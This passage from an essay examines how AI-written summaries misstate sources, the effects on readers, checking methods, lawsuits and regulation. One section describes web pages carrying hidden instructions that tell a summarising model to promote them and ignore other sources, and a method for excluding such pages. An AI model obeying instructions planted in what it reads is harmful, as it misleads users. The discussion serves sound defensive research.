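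The gap probably exaggerates the damage, because an accurate summary may have reminded people of a sign they had forgotten. With no summary, they might have scored below 83.6%. If half of the 328 people read a misleading summary, their score of 44.8% could easily differ from 50% by chance, though SmarterArticles calls it "worse than a coin toss". The timing was also unfavourable. In a similar experiment with slides, which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues ran in 1978, misleading information did more harm just before the memory test than straight after the event.

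An experiment with written sources found a weaker effect. People who read a misleading summary recalled slightly more false details than people who read an honest summary or no summary, but PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports that the difference could have been due to chance. People who discussed the material with a misleading chatbot recalled the most false details.

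Participants in the car experiment could not watch the clip again. Someone who approves AI-written minutes the day after a meeting cannot replay the meeting either, unless it was recorded. A checker should therefore have the source open rather than rely on memory.

### Effects on opinions and purchases

Summaries also influence what people think of an issue. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four publicly debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. Attitudes moved towards the summary's slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The effect was slightly larger when the summary was at the top of the page. The experiment did not test whether readers would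 notice that a summary misstated its sources, but it suggests that many would adopt such a summary's slant.

Changes of tone can also affect readers' decisions. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that models sometimes changed the framing of product reviews, most often from positive to neutral. This happened in 6% to 7% of summaries by Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo models and 21% by the small model Phi-3-mini. The researchers also tested readers on summaries that had become more positive, the opposite of the models' most common shift. After reading these, 83.7% said they would buy the product, compared with 52.3% after the original reviews, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* reports that readers would also pay 4.5% more.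 These figures show how much a change in tone can affect a decision, not the effect of an average summary.

Readers underestimate how much AI summaries influence them. In *First Impressions* (2026), 278 people read product reviews alongside AI summaries, and most expressed scepticism about the summaries. Yet people were influenced more by the summary than by the reviews about twice as often as they reported.

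Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, had 144 people read simulated online threads on political topics. Prose summaries made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less. Showing the percentage of commenters who agreed or disagreed can correct this false balance, but in the study it drew readers towards the majority more strongly than the comments alone did. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, found, however, that people wrote better comments when they had a summary.

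### Matching quotations against the source

Since readers check so little, software has to do most of the work. The easiest errors to detect are altered quotations:

1. Find every passage in quotation marks in the summary.
2. Ignore differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation.
3. Search the source for the same words in the same order.
4. If there is no match, find the closest passage and count the words that differ.

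This would have flagged Perplexity's change of Sharon Graham's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", in which two of the three words differ. In a safer design, the model gives only the position of a quotation, such as "sentence 14", and ordinary software copies the words from the source.

An exact quotation can still mislead. Suppose Lind had written, "The tax would work just as well on adults. That was the ministry's view, and we found no evidence for it." A summary that quoted only the first sentence would pass the test but reverse her position. The television clip of Frederick Price's sermon, in which he was speaking as an imaginary character, would also have passed. Showing the sentences before and after a quotation would expose both misrepresentations, but would make the quotation about three times as long.

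Matching words also does not establish who said them. ChatGPT quoted Zelensky as calling the minerals deal "balanced and fair", but his economy minister said that, and the quotation would pass if the source contained the minister's remark. Step 2 can also let an error through, because once the software ignores punctuation, ChatGPT's invented Trudeau quotation, "stupid trade war", matches news reports that put only "stupid" in quotation marks. The software should therefore ignore the style of quotation marks but not their position.

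False alarms are the main cost. The test flags translated quotations and tidied grammar, and a person has to decide whether the change matters.

### Linking each claim to a passage

Most citations lead to a whole page, so the reader has to find the relevant sentence. With passage links, software splits the summary into claims, finds the source passage closest in meaning to each one, and shows it beside the claim. If no passage is close enough, the software marks the claim as unsupported.

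This makes checking much faster. If each of 8.5 linked passages were 60 words long, a reader could read them all in about two minutes instead of 17. In Madison Williams-Hoffman's case, a link from "three measurements" to her methods section would have put the number 51 next to the error.

Passage links work badly when a passage's meaning depends on another part of the text. For example, if a philosopher describes an opponent's argument and a summary attributes it to the philosopher, the linked passage seems to confirm the error. Links also can't show what the summary left out. They don't help readers who don't open them, so it is better to display the passages for the most important claims by default.

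A useful summary may also lead fewer people to look at the source. *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* describes a field experiment in which informative AI summaries reduced views of the videos they summarised. Summaries that left out details to arouse curiosity increased interest in humanities and history videos but reduced interest in science videos.

### Having a second model check each claim

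Software can also check the claims for the reader. A second model compares each claim with the source, as in the claim-level measures, and the software then deletes or rewrites those that fail.

Models caught misstatements fairly well in Zyskind's tests and in the study of claims from Google's AI Overviews. But they can be biased about particular views, and a checker from the same developer as the summariser may misread a source in the same way.

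A checker's instructions determine which errors it looks for. *MemLife* (2026), a study of AI-written notes on first-person video, includes instructions for a model that corrects the notes. The model must remove or weaken unsupported claims and change as few words as possible, but a note that is "vague, brief or incomplete" still counts as supported. A checker with similar instructions would catch "Ortega and Lind expect the tax to work on adults" but pass "Ortega and Lind think the tax probably reduced teenage smoking in their sample", even though the second sentence leaves out their doubt about whether the tax works on adults.

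To find omissions, a checker has to start with the source's key facts and look for them in the summary. Another set of instructions in *MemLife* tells the checker to take a key fact about the video and decide whether the note states or implies it. A vaguer statement without the specific detail fails. For an article, the key facts could come from a list like the one an auditor would make.

Even a good checker raises many false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 claims are misstatements, and that a checker catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the accurate claims:

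misstatements caught = 30 × 0.90 = 27

accurate claims flagged = 970 × 0.05 ≈ 49

Almost two-thirds of the flagged claims would be accurate, so deleting every flagged claim would remove 49 true statements, some of which might be qualifiers, along with 27 errors. The software should instead replace a flagged claim with the author's own words, or send it to a person when the stakes are high.

### Recording stance and qualifiers separately

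A summariser can also fill in a short record of the author's position before it writes any prose. For Ortega and Lind, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder | Ortega and Lind |
| Claim | The tax reduced teenage smoking |
| Stance | They accept the claim |
| Strength | "probably" |
| Scope | "In our sample" |
| Exception | "we doubt it would work on adults" |
| Reason | Teenagers have little money and feel a price rise more |

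Software can then check that every entry in the record has a counterpart in the summary. It would flag "The tax reduced teenage smoking in their sample" because nothing in that sentence corresponds to "probably". The record can also accompany the summary when another tool shortens it, so that the second tool has access to the claim's original strength.

Indirect evidence suggests that this would help. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracked notes that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks) stored and repeatedly rewrote. Over successive rounds, the notes increasingly misstated when an event happened and whether it was planned, uncertain or complete. Three models failed later questions 84 to 93 percentage points more often when given a distorted note than when given a correct one. Those questions were about events and plans, not authors' opinions, but dropping "planned" from a note is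 very similar to dropping "probably" from a finding.

If the record is wrong, a summary that matches it will still pass the check. For example, if the model misses a joke and records the author as agreeing, the summary will repeat the mistake. A numerical scale for stance would be especially risky, because GPT-5.4 often read mild disagreement as strong. The model should therefore copy the entries for strength, scope and exceptions word for word from the source, so that quotation matching can check them.

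### Rewarding sources that agree

Hidden instructions can also distort a summary of many web pages by telling the model to promote the page that contains them. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks what to do in Paris. Three pages warn people to stay indoors because of severe weather, while two promote an outdoor amusement park and tell models to ignore everything else. A model that follows those instructions will recommend the park despite the warnings.

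Their method, Truthful Text Summarization, leaves out sources that don't agree with the others in an informative way. Websites want to appear in the summary, so the threat of exclusion should give them a reason to be honest. It works as follows:

1. Divide the sources at random into two groups.
2. Summarise each group and split the summary into single claims.
3. Record whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each claim from the other group's summary. No source can then influence the claims used to judge it.
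4. Score each source by comparing its stances with those of the others, and drop it if the score is below a threshold.
5. Write a new summary from the remaining sources.

The score for a pair of sources is:

score = (share of claims on which they take the same stance) − (how often one's stance on a claim matches the other's stance on a different claim)

A source's final score is the average of its scores against all the other sources. The subtraction removes agreement unrelated to the content. A page that contradicts everything agrees with other pages' denials about as often when the claims differ as when they are the same, so it scores about 0. When the researchers added four such pages to a test, a simple majority rule rewarded them, but this method scored them near zero and still ranked the truthful sources highest.

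In the main tests, each question had seven sources, including one with a plausible false answer and one with hidden instructions. The method's summaries contained the correct answer for 72.3% of questions in one collection and 77.1% in another. Ordinary summaries of the same sources did so for 25.1% and 15.6%. These figures measure factual accuracy, not whether the summaries represented each source fairly.

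Does the method protect an honest minority view? Suppose the other sources all support three claims about the cigarette tax and contradict three more.

| Source's stances | Same claim | Different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the others on all six | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Disagrees on one | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Disagrees on two | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Disagrees on three | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

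The threshold in the tests was 0.06, so a source that dissents on one or two points stays in, but one that disagrees on half the points drops out, however honest and careful it is. The mathematical guarantee that honesty is rewarded assumes that the other sources are informative on average, which may not be true when most of them share a mistake. Questions of values may have no correct answer that agreement could reveal.

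The main tests could not show how serious this is, because all the reliable sources came from a single reference answer and so none honestly disagreed with the others. For controversial subjects, a summariser could use the record from step 3 without dropping any sources, and write that four sources expect the tax to work on adults while Ortega and Lind doubt it. It would then need another way to remove pages with hidden instructions.

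### Which combination leaves the fewest errors?

Adding a different kind of check usually helps more than repeating the same one. Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 misstatements, of which 20 are harmful omissions. Two claim checkers that each independently miss 20% of the other 80 would together leave about 3 of them. But neither detects omissions, so about 23 errors would remain. Adding a check against a list of the author's main points that finds 80% of the omissions would reduce this to about 7. More errors would remain if the checkers tend to miss the same ones, as similar models probably do.

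The best combination is probably to work from the original text, record the author's qualifiers verbatim, and have software paste in the quotations. A model from a different developer should then check the claims in both directions. For a debate, the software should keep a separate record for each speaker. If someone will act on the summary, a person who knows the subject should read the source first and keep it open while checking the draft. This recommendation is a judgement based on how the parts work, since the studies tested them separately.

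Checking summaries with software costs fairly little. Jiang and colleagues' method, which compares every source with many claims, cost about seven cents per query with a small Google model, or $70,000 for a million queries. They suggest running it on only a sample of searches. Human review is much more expensive, and reviewing every summary would remove most of the benefit of having AI write them. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a tool that drafted police reports from body-camera audio did not change how long the reports took to complete. This is a reason not to assume that automatic drafting leaves time for careful review, though the trial doesn't show that checking used up the time saved.

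Faithful summaries are also longer and harder to read. "Ortega and Lind think a cigarette tax reduces teenage smoking" has 10 words but overstates their finding. "Ortega and Lind think the tax probably reduced teenage smoking in their sample, but doubt it would work on adults" has 20. A summary of a long paper can't include this much detail for every sentence, so it should state the source's stance, how strongly it is held and the most important exception, and link to the rest. The economists' original sentence has only 16 words, so here quoting it would be shorter and safer.

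## Which institutions would protect authors from AI misstatement?

People who fought corrupt copies and bad reports relied on six safeguards. AI summaries already have a rough equivalent of each.

| Safeguard | Historical example | Closest equivalent for AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | The opinion printed after a headnote | The article or paper behind a link |
| Traceable chain | Certificates naming who heard a text read | Citations |
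| Independent inspection | Bologna's inspectors of model textbooks | Tests by broadcasters and researchers |
| Named responsible party | Hansard's editor | The company that runs the product |
| Penalty | The fine for the Wicked Bible | Lawsuits |
| Route to correction | An MP's request to Hansard | Complaint forms and feedback buttons |

### The Elsevier case

Madison Williams-Hoffman needed several weeks and many messages to get Elsevier to correct the number of measurements its question-and-answer section gave for her paper, Times Higher Education reports. Her complaint should have been easy to settle, because the section was a fixed text on a public page, directly below the paper's abstract, and anyone could check the number. Elsevier had not told her about the section, so she never learned how long the error had been online. Elsevier later deleted the whole section, again without telling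 her. Her paper was about six months old when she found the error, which is when new research is most likely to be read and cited.

Elsevier replied that the section was part of a short trial with human oversight. It had labelled the text as AI-generated, linked to the sources and invited users to rate the answers. Readers could trace the text to those sources, but the checking was left to them, and they had no particular reason to suspect an error. A colleague of Williams-Hoffman, who studies bushfires, reported similar mistakes in an AI summary of his own paper, and the journal's editorial department never answered him.

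Two complaints are too few to show how often publishers ignore authors. But this error was easy to prevent. Journals keep contact details for each paper's author, so Elsevier could have sent Williams-Hoffman the text before it went online.

### Why chatbot answers are harder to check

A chatbot writes each answer afresh, so an inspector has no edition to approve. Suppose a chatbot reverses Ortega and Lind's view about adults in 5% of its answers about their cigarette tax. Someone who asks once will miss the error 95% of the time. Someone who asks 60 times will see it at least once with a probability of:

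1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

One correct answer after a repair doesn't prove that the company has fixed anything, either. Inspectors therefore have to test the system itself repeatedly, much as Bologna's inspectors checked the master copy of a textbook instead of every student's copy.

Most answers are also private, so Ortega can't see what a chatbot told a stranger about her paper, whereas Luther could buy a bad reprint of his own book. And there are far more authors than any guild or law-reporting council ever dealt with. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) puts Google's search index at several billion websites.

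A summary should change the wording, so comparing it with the source word for word won't catch every misstatement. Someone has to judge whether the summary has changed the source's position, as American courts do with altered quotations under *Masson*.

### Who answers for an AI summary?

Some AI errors recur often enough to prove in court. In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's name and *Betrugsmasche*, German for "fraud scheme", produced an AI Overview that said the publisher was known for disreputable practices. Searches six days later and on 10 February gave similar answers. The publisher and a subsidiary took Google to court and won an injunction on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026).

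Google argued that it was only passing on other people's content. The court disagreed because the overview was a new answer, arranged in a way no source had used, and only Google controlled the software. Some of the claims appeared in none of the cited pages, so the publishers could not sue the owners of those pages over them. Nobody would be responsible for those claims if Google were not.

Google also pointed to the links and the label saying AI had written the text. The court replied that the overview reads as a complete answer and gives a casual reader no reason to check it. This matches the evidence that readers of overviews rarely click on the cited sources.

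Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation. However, the ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Earlier, in September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for false overviews but rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons because it found that the overview was not false when read in full.

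The Munich case protected companies that an overview had accused, but it did little for the writers of the cited pages, to whom the overview had in effect attributed accusations they never made. A lawsuit in Minnesota has the same gap. The solar company Wolf River Electric says an overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. According to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, the company alleges in its complaint that Google cited four sources, none of which supported the claim. One was a *Star Tribune* article that mentioned Wolf River but not as a defendant. If the complaint is right, Google also misrepresented the newspaper's article, but it is the company that lost contracts and is seeking at least $110 million.

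In the United States, public figures also have to prove that the falsehood was knowing or reckless, which lawyers call "actual malice". The radio host Mark Walters lost a case against OpenAI on this ground. When the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, no American court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to TechYes' *Anti diversity activist robby starbuck is suing google now*.

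In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools invented accusations that he committed serious crimes, along with sources for them. He says he first alerted Google in December 2023 and wrote to it twice more in the summer of 2025, and his complaint alleges 22 false statements after those letters. Adams did not decide whether any of this is true, because a judge has to assume that it is at this stage.

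The case shows how hard it is to prove what a chatbot told other people. Google objected that Starbuck had not said who received the statements. He replied that two people had approached him about them, and that Google's own AI had put the number of recipients at 2,843,917. Google called this figure unreliable because Starbuck's case is that the AI makes false statements about him. Adams thought he had alleged enough for the case to continue. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she also declined to rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the AI can examine its own programming. Google's records would be much better evidence than a chatbot's account of itself.

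Using an author's name to sell AI-written advice raises a different legal question. In August 2025 the writing tool Grammarly introduced "Expert Review", which offered AI-generated suggestions purportedly from well-known writers, including Stephen King and the late Carl Sagan. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* says the writers had not agreed to this. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the journalist Julia Angwin filed a class action in March 2026 and that the company withdrew Expert Review.

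This is close to the wrong Kant described, in which someone makes people answerable for a speech they never authorised. But the suit is based on the use of the writers' identities, so it would probably not help Ortega and Lind if a summary correctly named them as its source but misstated their view.

### Should companies pay for misstatements?

The best argument for liability is that only the company can change its system. In the Munich case, the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied from its complaints address that it could not process the letter and directed the lawyers to an online form. Eight days later the overview still made similar claims, and Google asked for more information only on 24 February. A company that risked nothing by waiting could have taken even longer.

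The opposing argument is that lawsuits would be expensive and make companies too cautious. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) discusses a possible wave of costly litigation and explains why Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover text generated by a company's AI. A company worried about lawsuits might refuse to summarise anything controversial, or summarise it so vaguely that the author's view is lost.

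Defamation law also wouldn't cover most misstatements, because it protects only reputation. A chatbot that said Ortega and Lind expect the tax to work on adults would reverse their view without making anyone think less of them.

A narrower duty would suit authors better. A company would have to pay only if it left a misstatement in place after the author had pointed to the passage that contradicts it. The Munich court was wary of a similar rule for defamation, because a false accusation may not be obviously false to the company that receives the complaint. Misstatements of a text are usually easier to confirm, since the company only has to read the passage.

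### What regulators require

In June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content "clearly" and "accurately" in its AI search features, and to give users a clear way to reach the source. A publisher here means anyone who puts content on the web. Publishers can also withhold their content from those features without losing their place in ordinary search results. Google had until 3 December 2026 to meet most of these requirements, and three more months for page-by-page controls, according to the CMA's factsheet *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

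Accurate attribution most naturally means crediting the right page. An AI overview could credit and link to Ortega and Lind's paper but still reverse their view, and it is unclear whether this would break the rule on accurate attribution.

Google must also publicly explain how it monitors the accuracy of attribution and how publishers can report errors. But the CMA rejected three stronger measures.

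| Proposal | Who objected, and why | What the CMA chose instead |
|---|---|---|
| Google publishes measures of factual accuracy | Google said they would reveal secrets to rivals and be useless to publishers | An explanation of how Google measures accuracy |
| A formal complaints process for misattribution | The CMA feared complaints from a large share of billions of sites | Existing "thumbs up/down" buttons, and the right to withdraw content |
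| An independent audit at the start | Google called it inefficient and disproportionate | Google's own reports, with an audit possible later |

The objection to a complaints process depends on how many people would use it. If Google's index held three billion sites and one in 10,000 complained each year, Google would receive 300,000 complaints, or about 820 a day. That is a lot, but many would concern the same few errors, and Google could require each complaint to quote both the overview and the source. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* already requires Google to offer a way to settle disputes with publishers it has manually excluded from search, although such exclusions are presumably much rarer than misattributions.

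Withdrawing content is a poor substitute for correcting an error. If the journal withheld Ortega and Lind's paper, an overview could still describe their work from a newspaper report, which might be less accurate. The decision to withhold the paper would also belong to the journal, which controls the website.

Google must tell publishers how often users see and click on their content in AI features. These figures don't include the text of the AI overviews, so authors would still have to look for errors themselves.

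European Union law does not yet fill these gaps. The Munich court said that the EU's AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority but does not replace their right to sue. The EU opened a formal investigation of Google's AI features in December 2025, but PPC Land reports that it concerns competition and the use of publishers' content, not whether summaries are faithful.

Independent inspection still depends mainly on volunteers. The broadcasters behind the EBU and BBC study want continuous independent monitoring of AI assistants and are looking for ways to repeat their tests regularly. They are also pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and media pluralism. Regular tests would be useful because companies often change their models. But news organisations that want payment for their content should not be the only ones judging the results.

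### Stricter rules inside the courts

Courts have gone further with the texts they produce and receive. In September 2026, Quebec's courts issued guidelines that let judges use AI to rephrase or translate text they have already written, or to find information in specified sources. Judges may not use it to assess evidence or write the reasons for a decision. They must check the result and remain responsible for every quotation and reference. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) quotes the guidelines' statement that "no error can be attributed to the tool used." The courts acted after a newspaper found that a judge's decision cited cases that did not exist.

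Allowing AI to rephrase text still carries some risk, because models often change how certain a sentence sounds. A judge who checks only the quotations and references could miss a change from "may" to "does".

In October the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published new guidelines with examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses of AI. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that individual judges will not usually have to disclose that they used AI, just as they don't disclose help from a clerk, but courts must explain which tools they use, how they tested them and who oversees them. Canada's chief justice, Richard Wagner, had said in June that AI might summarise documents but should never analyse the facts and law to reach a judgment (Bronskill, 2026).

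According to *Canadian Lawyer*, one Canadian court allows its clerks to read the AI summaries in CanLII, a free legal database, to navigate a case, but not to cite them. This applies to AI the rule from *Detroit Timber* that a summary helps the reader but the judgment remains the authority.

Ontario plans to make lawyers certify the quotations in their court filings. Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* reports that a judge there recently referred a lawyer to the profession's regulator over a written argument that cited real cases but included invented quotations. Checking only that the cases existed would not have caught the invented quotations.

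These rules are easier to enforce than rules for chatbots because a court filing is a fixed text with a lawyer's name on it, the judgments it quotes are available, and the opposing lawyer has a reason to check them. Universities have some of the same advantages. Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, argue that AI cannot be accountable, so researchers who use its text must answer for every claim and credit ideas to the right people. They add that misattribution most harms people whose work already gets too little credit.

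Making users responsible for AI misstatements works when they publish the text under their own names. It doesn't protect authors when a reader sees an answer once and believes it, so the AI company has to be responsible for those answers.

### Should authors approve summaries of their work?

An author knows which qualifiers matter and can approve a summary once for all future readers. English judges similarly check law reports. Ortega and Lind could publish this summary with their paper: "The tax probably reduced teenage smoking in our sample. We doubt it would work on adults." Software could then show that summary instead of writing its own.

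Most research papers already have a summary, the abstract. Williams-Hoffman's colleague asked why researchers write abstracts if publishers will have AI summarise the papers anyway. A publisher that wants to save readers time could start by making abstracts easier to read.

The main objection to author approval is that authors have an interest in how they look. Thelwall found that claims in many fields tend to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A politician might approve a summary of a speech that leaves out an unpopular promise, and George Ward's office tried to turn an admission into a denial by editing Hansard. Authors may also approve a summary carelessly, as Chief Justice Waite did with the *Santa Clara* headnote, and dead authors can't approve one at all.

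Author-approved summaries are a good option for research if a journal editor or reviewer also compares them with the paper. Each should be dated and labeled as the author's own account. Summaries of statements by politicians and companies should instead quote the original and keep the speaker's later explanation separate. Authors should be able to point out errors in any summary of their work, but not to veto an accurate one they dislike.

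### Should someone certify AI products?

A certifier could test a product before readers rely on it. With a random sample of 1,000 answers, it could estimate an error rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. One of the CMA's reasons for dropping measures of factual accuracy was that publishing them for Google alone would put Google at a disadvantage. A certifier could avoid this by giving every company the same test.

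But a certificate can soon be out of date. One issued before AI Overviews moved to Gemini 3, for example, would have given readers little evidence of how well the new version's links supported its answers. Companies that knew a test's questions could also train their models to do well on it.

The greater danger is political, because a government body that decided which AI summaries of political views were acceptable would have a power much like that of England's book licensers. It could favour its own account of the opposition, or refuse certificates to small companies that threatened large ones.

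Certification is safer if it is voluntary and several independent bodies can offer it. These bodies should certify measured error rates rather than approve individual summaries. They should also publish old test questions so that others can challenge the marking. Each certificate should expire when the AI company changes its model.

### Which safeguards should come first?

The table ranks the six safeguards from 1 (best) to 6. The rankings are judgments, because historical systems usually combined several safeguards and famous cases may not be typical.

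| Safeguard | Historical evidence | Feasibility now | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | 1 | 1 | Editors could restore Nietzsche's notes because the notebooks survived. Many sources are already online. |
| Named responsible party | 2 | 2 | Hansard and the law reports became more reliable once an institution answered for them. AI products already carry a company's name. |
| Independent inspection | 3 | 4 | Printers' correctors caught errors before publication. Sampling works for AI, but somebody has to pay for it. |
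| Route to correction | 4 | 5 | Ward's answer was quickly restored, but Engels's text took 30 years. The number of possible complaints is huge. |
| Traceable chain | 5 | 3 | Chains helped scholars, but people could invent them. Links are cheap, but readers seldom follow them. |
| Penalty | 6 | 6 | The fine for the Wicked Bible came after copies were sold. Lawsuits are slow and mostly protect reputations. |

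A reference copy needs a rule that it overrides the summary when the two conflict. Lawyers had no such rule in *Santa Clara*. AI companies could apply one now by showing the author's own words beside a summary's most important claims.

Corrections rank low partly because they are hard to provide at scale, but they are the only safeguard that directly helps an author whose views a product already misstates. Companies could begin with reversed positions and invented quotations, which do the most harm and are fairly easy to confirm. After each repair, they should ask the product the original question many times and tell the author the result.

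Penalties alone would protect authors less than the other options, but companies can easily ignore a complaints process that carries no penalty. Regulators should therefore fine companies for leaving confirmed errors uncorrected, not for every error a model makes.
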